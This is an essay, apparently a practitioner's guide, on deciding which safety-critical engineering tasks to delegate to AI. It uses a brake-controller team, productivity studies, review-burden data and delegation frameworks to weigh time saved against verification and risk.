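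A signature from someone who doesn't understand the work can't satisfy a rule that reserves the work to people. An independent reviewer who signs a hazard analysis without reading it hasn't reviewed it. Where the rule only requires someone to accept responsibility, a licensing board can discipline the person who signed, but the signature alone doesn't meet the duty that goes with it. Texas expects the engineer to have reviewed the output, and North Carolina expects the engineer to be able to explain the decisions.

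Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability has to rest with at least one person who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. They are writing about products that contain generative AI, but the condition applies equally to engineering done with it. A company doesn't meet it by having two people sign off on a brake function if the engineer who understands the function can't stop its release and the manager who can stop it has never read the requirement.

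Before an engineer signs for the brake function, a colleague could ask why the limit is 180 bar, what happens if the pressure sensor fails, and which test would have caught a mistaken limit of 810 bar. The engineer should answer without consulting the AI and be able to show how they would reach 180 bar by another method. If they can't, they should hand the decision to someone who can, or delay signing until they have done the work themselves.

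## Whether delegation saves time once checking is counted

The net time saved by giving a task to AI is the time a person would have taken to do it, less the time spent instructing the AI and checking and correcting its output. Checking includes the time an engineer needs to understand the AI's work well enough to defend a result, such as the brake pressure limit, before signing.

Suppose a task takes an engineer eight hours by hand. With an AI, she spends half an hour specifying the task and two hours checking the result. In 30% of cases she also spends four hours on repairs, which adds 1.2 hours on average. The average total is 3.7 hours, so delegation saves 4.3 hours. Counting only the half-hour spent specifying the task would put the saving at 7.5 hours.

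The saving depends heavily on how long repairs take. If the AI's faulty versions are so tangled that the engineer has to start again by hand, each one takes eight hours to put right instead of four, and the average saving falls from 4.3 hours per task to 3.1. A team that first spends 200 hours on a trial of the AI must delegate 47 tasks, saving 4.3 hours on each, to recover that time, and it may have to repeat part of the trial for each new model.

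At $100 an hour, saving 4.3 hours is worth $430. Suppose that, compared with an engineer doing the task by hand, delegation adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an undetected error that would cost the company $1 million. The added expected loss is $1,000, more than twice the saving. Delegation breaks even at an added risk of 4.3 in 10,000 ($430 divided by $1 million).

A team will seldom know whether its risk is above or below that line. It would need about 7,000 trials without an undetected error to show, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 4.3 in 10,000. If an error would cost only $10,000, the break-even risk is 4.3%, and about 70 clean trials are enough. Cutting the check from two hours to one saves another $100, but the added expected loss exceeds that saving if the shorter check raises the chance of a $1 million error by more than 1 in 10,000.

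### When the error could kill someone

In the example, the company risks its own money. If the error could kill a driver, then under safety practice an engineering team may not justify adding the danger by putting a money value on the driver's life and repeating the calculation. This is partly because the company keeps the $430 while the people in the car bear the risk. Governments do make a similar calculation when they decide whether a new safety rule is worth its cost.

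Small risks also add up, even when each decision to delegate looks reasonable on its own. A project that delegates 1,000 tasks, each at the break-even risk of 4.3 in 10,000, has about a 35% chance of at least one undetected error.

Safety decisions can take cost into account, but British law sets a much stricter test than break-even. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they can leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

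An integrity level sets the minimum evidence that a product must have, and the ratings that determine the level don't include the engineering time needed to produce that evidence. For a level D brake function, the team should first list the ways of doing the task that would supply the evidence, including doing it by hand. It can then choose the quickest. If the two-hour check is part of the evidence, the team must keep it, even if the cost calculation favours dropping it. Because the required evidence is only a minimum, a team that knows delegation would make the brakes more dangerous shouldn't delegate just because the product would meet the requirement.

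### METR's trials

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

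The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind today's models, so the slowdown is out of date. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but were wrong about whether AI would save them time. That misjudgement is still relevant, because a better model doesn't make people better at judging their own speed.

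In screen recordings, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and showing no activity on screen. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and said it didn't use their unwritten knowledge of the project. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which may matter for brake software that the same engineer has maintained for years.

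METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of the size.

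A trial can miss a large saving if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose ten tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI saves 20% overall, but if developers submit only the other six, the trial will show no saving. The first trial may have had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

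A team can copy METR's design by flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task, limiting the trial to tasks it would be content to do either way. It should list the tasks before flipping the coin, include every listed task in the results, and log all the time spent, including repairs weeks later. Judging by the spread of results in METR's first trial, a trial of 30 tasks would reliably detect a saving only if AI cut the time nearly in half.

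### A company that doubled its output

Timing individual tasks can also miss the extra work that AI creates for other people. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

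The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, so nobody can tell how much of it came from AI. Even the 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

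Most of the gain was in newer code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. A team that maintains ten-year-old brake software should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% after it, while AI reviewed about 19% before and 84% after. By these figures, for every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 had no human reviewer; afterward there were 310, and about 99 had none.

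Part of the time saved therefore came from people checking less. To keep reviewing 89% of the pull requests, staff would have had to do about 30% more reviews than they did. The reviews they did were also often less thorough, since the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring. But a change is reversed only if somebody notices a problem, and a rare brake fault could go unnoticed for years. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the developers' gains.

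*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from a few very prolific contributors rather than from AI users in general.

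### Much more code, few more releases

Companies often measure AI's benefits by counting pull requests. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, notes that Uber reported 52% more pull requests from its heaviest AI users but did not mention quality. A pull request is also only a proposed change and may be far from a finished product.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub all the way to release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

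| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because each stage needs human work that AI has not sped up as much. Somebody has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide whether it is ready. The researchers estimate the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and this human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code could not make up for any shortage of human effort.

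A simple version of their model shows how tight a limit 0.25 is. Suppose code and human effort count equally, human effort stays fixed, and AI multiplies the amount of code by *x*. Finished output is then multiplied by:

(½*x*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The study wasn't randomised, and its count of releases may understate the benefit, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single new feature. But the researchers also found that, in four app marketplaces, total use of new apps had not risen since mid-2025, although developers had launched more of them. Most of this software needs no certification. A certified product goes through more human stages before release, so the gains from faster coding would probably shrink even further.

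### The limit set by the rest of the project

A team can estimate the limit for its own project. If coding takes a share *p* of the total effort and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding is 15% of the effort. Even if AI reduced coding time to nothing, a project that used to take 100 weeks would still take 85, making it only about 1.18 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

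The 15% is an assumption, but the aviation standard DO-178C shows how small a part coding can play. Of its 71 objectives for level A software, 43 concern verification and only one is developing the source code. These counts don't measure effort, because some objectives take more work than others. Engineers often estimate that verification takes half or more of the effort on such software, but a team should use its own time sheets for its own estimate.

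If verification takes 50% of a project's effort and coding takes 15%, halving verification time makes the project 1.33 times as fast, a bigger gain than eliminating coding. But if AI-written code makes verification take 30% longer, the extra work cancels the time saved by eliminating coding.

The safest way to shorten verification is to delegate only the preparation. An AI could set up test equipment files or draft the table that links each test to a requirement, and a program could confirm that every requirement has a test. An engineer would still decide whether each test is good. If engineers' reviews are holding up the project, using AI to write code faster will only lengthen the review queue.

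### Where the savings are largest

Delegation can save a great deal of time when an existing program supplies the right answers to check the new work against. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

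The translation took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. It would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, or about $600,000 at $100 an hour. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the company had an interest in a good result.

Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million individual checks. Its developers had written the suite in a language other than Zig or Rust, so it could test both versions. Willison (2026) calls this a "crucial enabling factor". Two AI reviewers also examined each piece of translated code, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

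The new version passed every test but had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, a Zig check called an assertion runs in every version of the program, but the similar-looking Rust check is removed from the version users receive, along with any code inside it that the program needs.

GitHub similarly moved the software that runs its Copilot agent to Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review, while continuing to release new versions. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. The work went through 128 pull requests, averaging more than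 6,000 lines each. Few people can read that much code closely in one review, so GitHub probably relied mostly on the tests to check it.

A brake controller team could use the same approach to move old code to a new chip, running the old and new programs on ten million recorded inputs and investigating every difference. The comparison would have to cover timing as well as results, because the right pressure can still arrive too late. Matching the old program would also preserve its mistakes, such as a limit of 810 bar instead of 180. The team would still have to produce the evidence its safety standard requires for the new version. An entirely new function, such as the company's first automatic emergency braking, has no old program to compare against.

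AI may also speed up a whole organisation when success is easy to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress at the company, whose staff report large gains from AI. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment suggests that human bottlenecks can be reduced, but hazard analysis isn't a well-defined task in this sense.

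### Work that nobody would otherwise do

Sumner says of rewriting Bun by hand, "We never would've done that." The realistic alternative was to keep fixing crashes one at a time. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) similarly describes a rewrite of that size as unaffordable before agents. In such cases, comparing the AI's time with the time a person would have taken exaggerates the saving, because no person would have done the work. The team should ask whether the result is worth the money and time spent on it, including the time spent checking. METR (2026) makes a similar distinction by asking survey respondents separately how much AI increases their speed and how much it increases the value of what they produce.

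Some of this extra work could make products safer. Suppose an AI reads 20 years of a carmaker's warranty claims and flags 100 possible patterns. An engineer spends ten minutes on each, or about 17 hours, and finds three real problems, one of them in the brakes. The team has spent more time than it would have without the AI, since nobody would otherwise have read the claims, but finding a brake fault is well worth 17 hours. If the AI misses a pattern, the team is no worse off than before, as long as nobody drops an existing check because the AI has read the claims.

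## Sorting one team's tasks: a worked example

Engineers who use AI every day have their own rules for what to give it, and several groups of researchers have published more formal ones. These rules overlap a good deal, and a team can draw on them for most of the questions it needs to sort its tasks.

### What Anthropic's engineers delegate and keep

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. This was the lowest band in the *Claude at Work Survey*, so people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who could delegate a sixth of their work. Some may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others to mean light oversight.

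The engineers mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, well defined or repetitive, and code whose quality didn't matter much. They kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would see the problem.

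These findings are old, from when the best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and the boundary between work given to AI and work kept by engineers was already moving. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of the company's Claude Code use between February and August 2025. The respondents also worked for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously, so they may have judged it too favorably.

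Many of them delegated what bored them. LeadDev's *When you should delegate to AI (and when you shouldn’t)* (2026) likewise recommends delegating only work that is verifiable, low-risk, boring and easy to define as "done". Wanting help with boring work is understandable, but boring work can still be safety-critical. For example, missing one wrong value when comparing 600 bolt torques with a drawing could kill someone.

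People use AI for more than trivial work. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) graded 250,000 conversations with an AI assistant on a scale from 0 (private tasks that are easy to reverse) to 3 (irreversible tasks or those with major public, financial or legal consequences). Software development averaged 1.37, between internal tasks with moderate stakes (1) and tasks that affect outsiders or are hard to undo (2).

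### Three published frameworks

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics to consider before delegating a task. They are its complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource needs, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, subjectivity and "contextuality", which means how much background information the task needs and how sensitive that information is. Its most useful advice is to split any task whose result nobody can verify into smaller and smaller pieces until someone can verify each one. It also acknowledges that for high-consequence work, monitoring an AI may cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

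*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* sets six conditions for using an agent. The task should be open-ended, involve messy information and require action in several systems. People should be able to see whether the work is going well, and the team should be able to limit any harm. The team must also state in advance how much better than the current process the agent has to be.

In two invented examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges meets all six conditions, while one that comments on code fails four, even though it could hardly hurt anyone. It fails because several of the conditions test whether a task needs an agent at all, and a single prompt to a model would be enough for the code comments. The hospital agent's authority is still limited. It may read a patient's chart by itself and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign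 a discharge order.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) rates each task on four things: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that kind of task. A table then converts the ratings into a level of autonomy. Every AI starts as "unproven" on each kind of task, however capable it is in general. If the consequences are severe and the task is either poorly defined or hard to verify, the table rules out using AI.

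In all three frameworks, the criteria include how bad an error would be and whether anyone could detect it. Anthropic's engineers arrived at much the same criteria through experience. That agreement is reassuring, but nobody has shown that teams following any of these frameworks make fewer serious errors. The boundary proposal draws on advice from two practitioners, and its researchers say it still needs testing on real systems. Bara calls the thresholds in *HAIF* reasoned estimates. One of them lets an AI reach the highest level of autonomy after eight cycles of work at the level below. If each cycle contained a single task, eight tasks without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

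Bara's table rates verifiability only as high, medium or low. Under *HAIF*, teams also record how often reviewers accept faulty work, and teams more experienced with the framework can plant errors to measure how many their reviewers catch. In safety-critical work, a team needs those figures before delegating a task, because they show how many errors would get through.

### One procedure

A team can combine these criteria with the evidence on checks, trials and time into six questions:

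1. Do the rules require a person to do this task? If so, a person does it and the team can skip the remaining questions. If the rules require only a signature, the team names the person who will sign and carries on.
2. How much harm could an undetected error do? The team grades injury and reputation separately.
3. What independent check would catch an error? If nothing would, a person does the task. If only an engineer's judgement would, the AI may draft and the engineer decides.
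4. Does a local trial show that few enough errors get past the automatic checks? Until it does, an engineer decides on every output.
5. Can the team contain the action and undo it? If it can't, a person takes the final step, however good the AI's draft is.
6. Does delegation save time once the team has counted instructing, checking and repairing? If it doesn't, the AI has to improve the result to be worth using.

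The AI can work without any check only if an undetected error would do little harm and someone could easily undo it.

The questions about rules and harm come first because a team can usually answer them in an afternoon, whereas a trial may take months. In the third question, the team considers what its experienced engineers know. If a check works only because one engineer remembers what happened in winter testing, the team will lose the check when she retires.

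### The team and its ten tasks

This example uses an invented team that develops a brake controller with integrity level D and also handles reports of failures on the road. The table gives the team's answers, including invented trial results. A dash means an earlier answer already settled the matter.

| Task | Must a person do it? | Harm | Independent check | Local trial | Can the team undo it? | Time saved? | Mode of work |
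|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The independent review only | High | None for missing hazards | Too few cases | Until release | No | Person does it, then AI suggests additions |
| Safety requirements | No | High | Engineer's review; vehicle tests for some | 9 of 120 wrong | Until release | Yes | AI drafts, engineer decides |
| Top-level control function | No | High | Human-written tests, static analysis, vehicle tests | 1 of 60 still faulty after automatic checks | Until release | A little | AI drafts, engineer decides |
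| Unit tests | No | Medium, or high if no later test covers the same behaviour | Planted faults; comparison with the requirement | 0 of 299 bad after the checks | Yes | Yes | Checks decide, or an engineer where harm is high |
| Coding-rule fixes | No | High | Rule checker; engineer's review | 6 of 300 changed what the code did | Until release | A little | AI drafts, engineer decides |
| Build-script migration | No | Low | Old and new scripts must produce identical files | Not needed, as the check covers all the output | Yes | Yes | AI does it, checks decide |
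| Triage of field failures | No | High | Keyword rules; a sample read by engineers | 37 of 40 brake faults found | Reports yes, crashes no | Yes | Engineer decides on flagged reports; rules and a sample check the rest |
| Recall recommendation | The signature only | High | None in time | Too few cases | No | In gathering evidence | Person does it |
| Public safety notice | The signature only | High, for injury and reputation | Engineer compares it with the recall file | 3 of 30 wrong | No | Yes | AI drafts, engineer decides |
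| Release approval | Yes | High | – | – | – | – | Person does it |

Eight of the ten tasks have the same harm grade, so the sorting depends mostly on how each task's output can be checked. The safety notice and the recall recommendation are equally serious and equally hard to take back, but an engineer can check the notice line by line against the recall file and has no such reference for checking whether a recall is justified.

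None of the ten tasks suits an AI working alone. The minutes of the team's weekly meeting probably would.

### Hazard analysis

The hazard analysis is a hard case because an AI could clearly help with it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, one model listed eight losses that automatic emergency braking could cause, including rear-end collisions from unintended braking, the loss in the steel-bridge example. Bara's table would still exclude AI from this task because mistakes could have severe consequences and the work is hard to verify. That seems too strict. If the engineers do their full analysis anyway, an extra suggestion only adds the time it takes to read.

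Siddique argues that the order of work matters more than whether the team uses AI. Engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards tend to think in its categories, and they spend their time checking the list instead of looking for hazards it missed. They may also doubt a hazard that only they have noticed. Managers who have seen the AI finish in minutes may cut the time for the analysis.

Siddique puts illustrative numbers on this. Suppose engineers working alone find 85% of the hazards and an AI working alone finds 65%. If the AI goes first, the four effects multiply, and the engineers find under 9% of what it missed:

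0.65 + 0.35 × (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 68%

If the engineers go first, they keep their full 85%. The AI then finds some of what they missed, although their list limits its thinking and they reject some of its good suggestions:

0.85 + 0.15 × (0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 90%

Nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering, so the percentages themselves mean little. The calculation also applies a time cut to only one of the two orders. The last factor in the first formula, 0.6, represents managers cutting the engineers' time by 40%. Siddique accepts that they might do so when the engineers go first too, but the 90% assumes they don't. If the same cut reduces the engineers' 85% to 51%, the second result falls to about 67%, slightly worse than letting the AI go first. With no cut in either case, the result is 70% when the AI goes first and 90% when the engineers do. On these assumptions,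 having the engineers go first helps only if managers don't cut their time.

The team therefore keeps its old schedule for the analysis. Two engineers each write a list of hazards, and neither sees the AI's suggestions until both have finished. The AI works from the design documents without seeing the engineers' lists, so they can't narrow its search. Using the AI saves no time here, but the team does it because the AI may find a hazard the engineers missed.

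The results in *SAFARI* suggest that the engineers should consider any new person or situation the AI mentions, but work out the chain of events and the rating themselves. The paper covers only one kind of fault, in which a car produces drive force by itself. When a program compared the models' answers with experts' answers, most scores for naming the people at risk were above 0.9 out of 1, but the best score for reproducing the chain of events was 0.20. In one case, the experts had put the car on a downhill road, and the model described a straight one. In another, a model rated a hazard D when the experts had rated it B, apparently because it did not account for the driver already slowing and having 33 metres to spare.

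### Unit tests

Unit tests are numerous, dull and easy to run, which makes them attractive work to give to AI. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi and Luo, 2026) examined 14,320 tests written by four models. Nearly 20% failed to run successfully, and 15.6% of those failures involved a wrong expected answer. These failures waste time, but they are visible. Tests that run and pass but check too little are more dangerous because people may not notice the problem. The study found that the models concentrated on normal inputs and neglected unusual values and error cases.

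Planting faults in the code helps expose weak tests, but it can miss a wrong expected answer. Suppose the AI has copied the mistaken limit of 810 bar from the code into a test. If the team plants a fault by changing the limit to 820, the test fails and so appears sound. For a similar reason, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* rules out scoring tests by planted faults when the code may be wrong. Such scoring uses only tests that pass on the existing code, so it discards any test that has found a real bug.

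The team therefore needs a second check that compares each expected answer with the requirement. In the automotive code that Zinovyeva and colleagues used, comments cite the number of each requirement, and software looks up the full text. If the brake team keeps similar records, a program could confirm that a test of the pressure limit expects 180 bar. It could also send every test that fails on the existing code to an engineer, who decides whether the test or the code is wrong.

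With both checks in place, none of the 299 tests in the trial was bad, so the rate of bad tests is probably below 1%. That is good enough where a later test on a real vehicle would measure the same behaviour, but not where the unit test is the only check. Suppose 60 of the 360 tests the AI writes each year are the only check on the behaviour they cover. For each of these, an engineer works out the expected answer before seeing the AI's version, then decides whether to accept the test. At 20 minutes each, this takes 20 hours a year.

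### Triage of field failures

The team receives 2,000 reports a month from garages and drivers, most of them about squeaks and worn pads. An engineer needs about three minutes to read each one, or 100 hours a month. The AI separates reports that may involve a dangerous fault from routine ones.

For its trial, the team used 40 old reports that inspections had later traced to real brake faults. The engineers who first read them had flagged 34, and the AI flagged 37. Only one report was missed by both. The AI flagged three more than the engineers, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

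If the AI flags 300 reports a month and nobody reads the 1,700 it calls routine, it is handling those 1,700 alone, on a task with a high harm grade. The planning documents might still describe the arrangement as "AI drafts, engineer decides".

Two additions make it safer. Any report that mentions an injury, a longer stopping distance or a soft pedal goes to an engineer, whatever the AI's assessment. Engineers also read a random 200 of the remaining 1,700 reports, which brings their total to about 500 with the 300 flagged ones and takes 25 hours. If five of the 1,700 describe the same new fault, a sample of 200 has about a 47% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 600 raises that chance to about 89% and takes 20 more hours. The larger sample is worth the extra time because the team still saves 55 hours a month compared with before.

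A random sample is much more likely to catch a recurring fault than to catch a single unusual report. The old reports in the trial also can't show how the AI handles a fault that nobody has seen before. The team should therefore have engineers read every report alongside the AI for the first few months, particularly after a new model of car goes on sale.

The triage also affects the recall recommendation. If the AI has filed ten brake failures as routine and then assembles the evidence for a recall, its summary may omit the same ten. The engineer who writes the recommendation should search the original reports herself.

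### How a better check changes an answer

Coding-rule fixes are meant to make code follow standards such as MISRA without changing what it does. In the team's trial, 6 of 300 fixes did change what the code does, so an engineer reviews every fix. At ten minutes each, 300 fixes a month take 50 hours to review, which is most of the time the AI saves.

The team then buys a conventional program that checks whether two versions of a function give the same results for every possible input. The program confirms 240 of the month's 300 fixes and passes the other 60 to an engineer, which cuts review time from 50 hours to ten. In a new trial of 299 fixes that the program had confirmed, the team finds none that altered the results. For confirmed fixes, the answer to the third question is now an automatic check, and the mode changes to "AI does it, checks decide". The new program may also need tool qualification.

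The 60 rejected fixes will include many extra guards of the kind Zinovyeva and colleagues found in AI-written code. When a guard triggers, it changes what the function does, so an engineer has to decide whether the change is safe. The program compares only results, so the team measures timing separately.

Better trial results alone would do less to change who decides on the top-level control function. One faulty function in 60 is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 8%. If a new model handled 299 functions with no fault left after the automatic checks, the rate would probably be below 1%, but one dangerous fault in 100 functions would still be far too many for a level D product. The engineer keeps the decision until the team has a stronger check, such as a proof of the most important properties.

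### When to give a task back to people

Bara recommends giving an AI more autonomy only after several cycles of good results, but letting any member of the team reduce it without formal approval. This is sensible because the team loses only some hours if a task goes back to people unnecessarily, whereas an unsafe delegation may continue until somebody is hurt.

The brake team should move a task back at least one mode, pending a new trial or review, if any of these things happens:

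- The supplier changes the model, or the team changes its instructions, files or tools. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* adds that the new trial should confirm that the agent still stops and asks when it should, as well as whether its answers are right.
- An error gets past every check and reaches a vehicle.
- An automatic check misses a planted error, or stops running without anyone noticing.
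- A key reviewer leaves, or has too many reviews to do them properly.
- The team drops a check, or gives it to an AI similar to the one that does the work.
- The output starts to affect a more critical function, or the agent gains access to more systems.
- A regulator, standard or customer introduces a new requirement for the task.

A missed planted error is harder to interpret when the reviewer is a person. A program that misses a fault once will probably miss it every time, but even a good human reviewer misses some faults. If she catches 80% of planted errors and the team plants five a month, she will miss at least one in about two months out of three. The team should therefore look at her catch rate over several months, and act at once only if the error she missed could have injured someone.

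Engineers can take a task back from the AI only if somebody can still do it. For each delegated task, the team should name a person who has done it by hand in the past year. It should also decide in advance what happens to work in progress. A half-finished set of unit tests can wait a week, but reports of brake failures will keep coming, and someone has to read them the same day.

### People make mistakes too

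One objection to the procedure is that it tests AI strictly but assumes people are reliable. People make many of the same mistakes as AI, so keeping a task with them isn't automatically the cautious choice. Shi and Luo note that human-written tests also concentrate on normal inputs, and the engineers who reviewed *SAFARI*'s cases disagreed about one in ten. In the brake team's trial, the AI found more of the dangerous reports than the engineers had.

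The team should therefore measure its engineers' errors too, and compare how many of the engineers' and the AI's errors get through all the checks. Suppose engineers would have got 12 of the trial's 120 safety requirements wrong, compared with the AI's 9. Suppose also that reviewers catch 8 of the engineers' errors, because they know what their colleagues tend to forget, but only 4 of the AI's, because those look more plausible. Then 4 of the engineers' errors get through and 5 of the AI's, so the existing process is slightly safer even though the AI makes fewer errors. If the reviewers learned to catch two more of the AI's errors, using the AI would be safer.

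The comparison should also allow for how errors spread. An engineer who misunderstands a requirement usually gets her own functions wrong, whereas an AI may make the same mistake in every function the team gives it. If somebody notices the pattern, this can be an advantage for the AI, because one correction to its instructions may fix all the functions.

If nobody has measured how many dangerous errors get through with either the AI or the existing process, the team can reasonably keep the existing process for a while, because they at least know how it has failed before. That argument gets weaker the longer the team puts off measuring. If a fair trial shows that fewer dangerous errors get through when the AI does the work, the team should give the work to the AI, even if doing so saves no time.

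### Rules age faster than models improve

The second objection is that any list of what AI may do will soon be out of date. Anthropic's survey is an example, since the models its engineers used in August 2025 are now far behind. A newer survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 according to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), suggests that users now expect much more. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 51% of roughly 9,700 users thought AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks. Only 18% said at least 60%, so the headline somewhat overstates the result. The two surveys can't show how fast the boundary has moved, because they asked different people different questions, and a task that AI "could handle" may still need checking.

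A rule such as "AI may not write control functions" becomes outdated quickly because it gives no reason. The six questions should stay useful longer. Bara makes the same argument for *HAIF*, which doesn't list tasks that AI can or can't do but lets the division of work change as evidence accumulates.

Some answers also go out of date faster than others. Within weeks, a new model can change the trial result and the time saved, but it doesn't change how much harm a brake fault can do, whether the team can withdraw a published notice, or who must approve a release. In the brake team's table, a much better model would help most with the safety requirements and the safety notice, because the engineers would have fewer errors to fix. It would help much less with the hazard analysis or the recall recommendation, because the team still couldn't find out in time whether the answer was right.

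The team can date every row of its table and repeat any trial more than six months old. Old rules can also become too lax in practice because, as Bara points out, the more capable an AI becomes, the harder it is to persuade a busy team to keep checking it.
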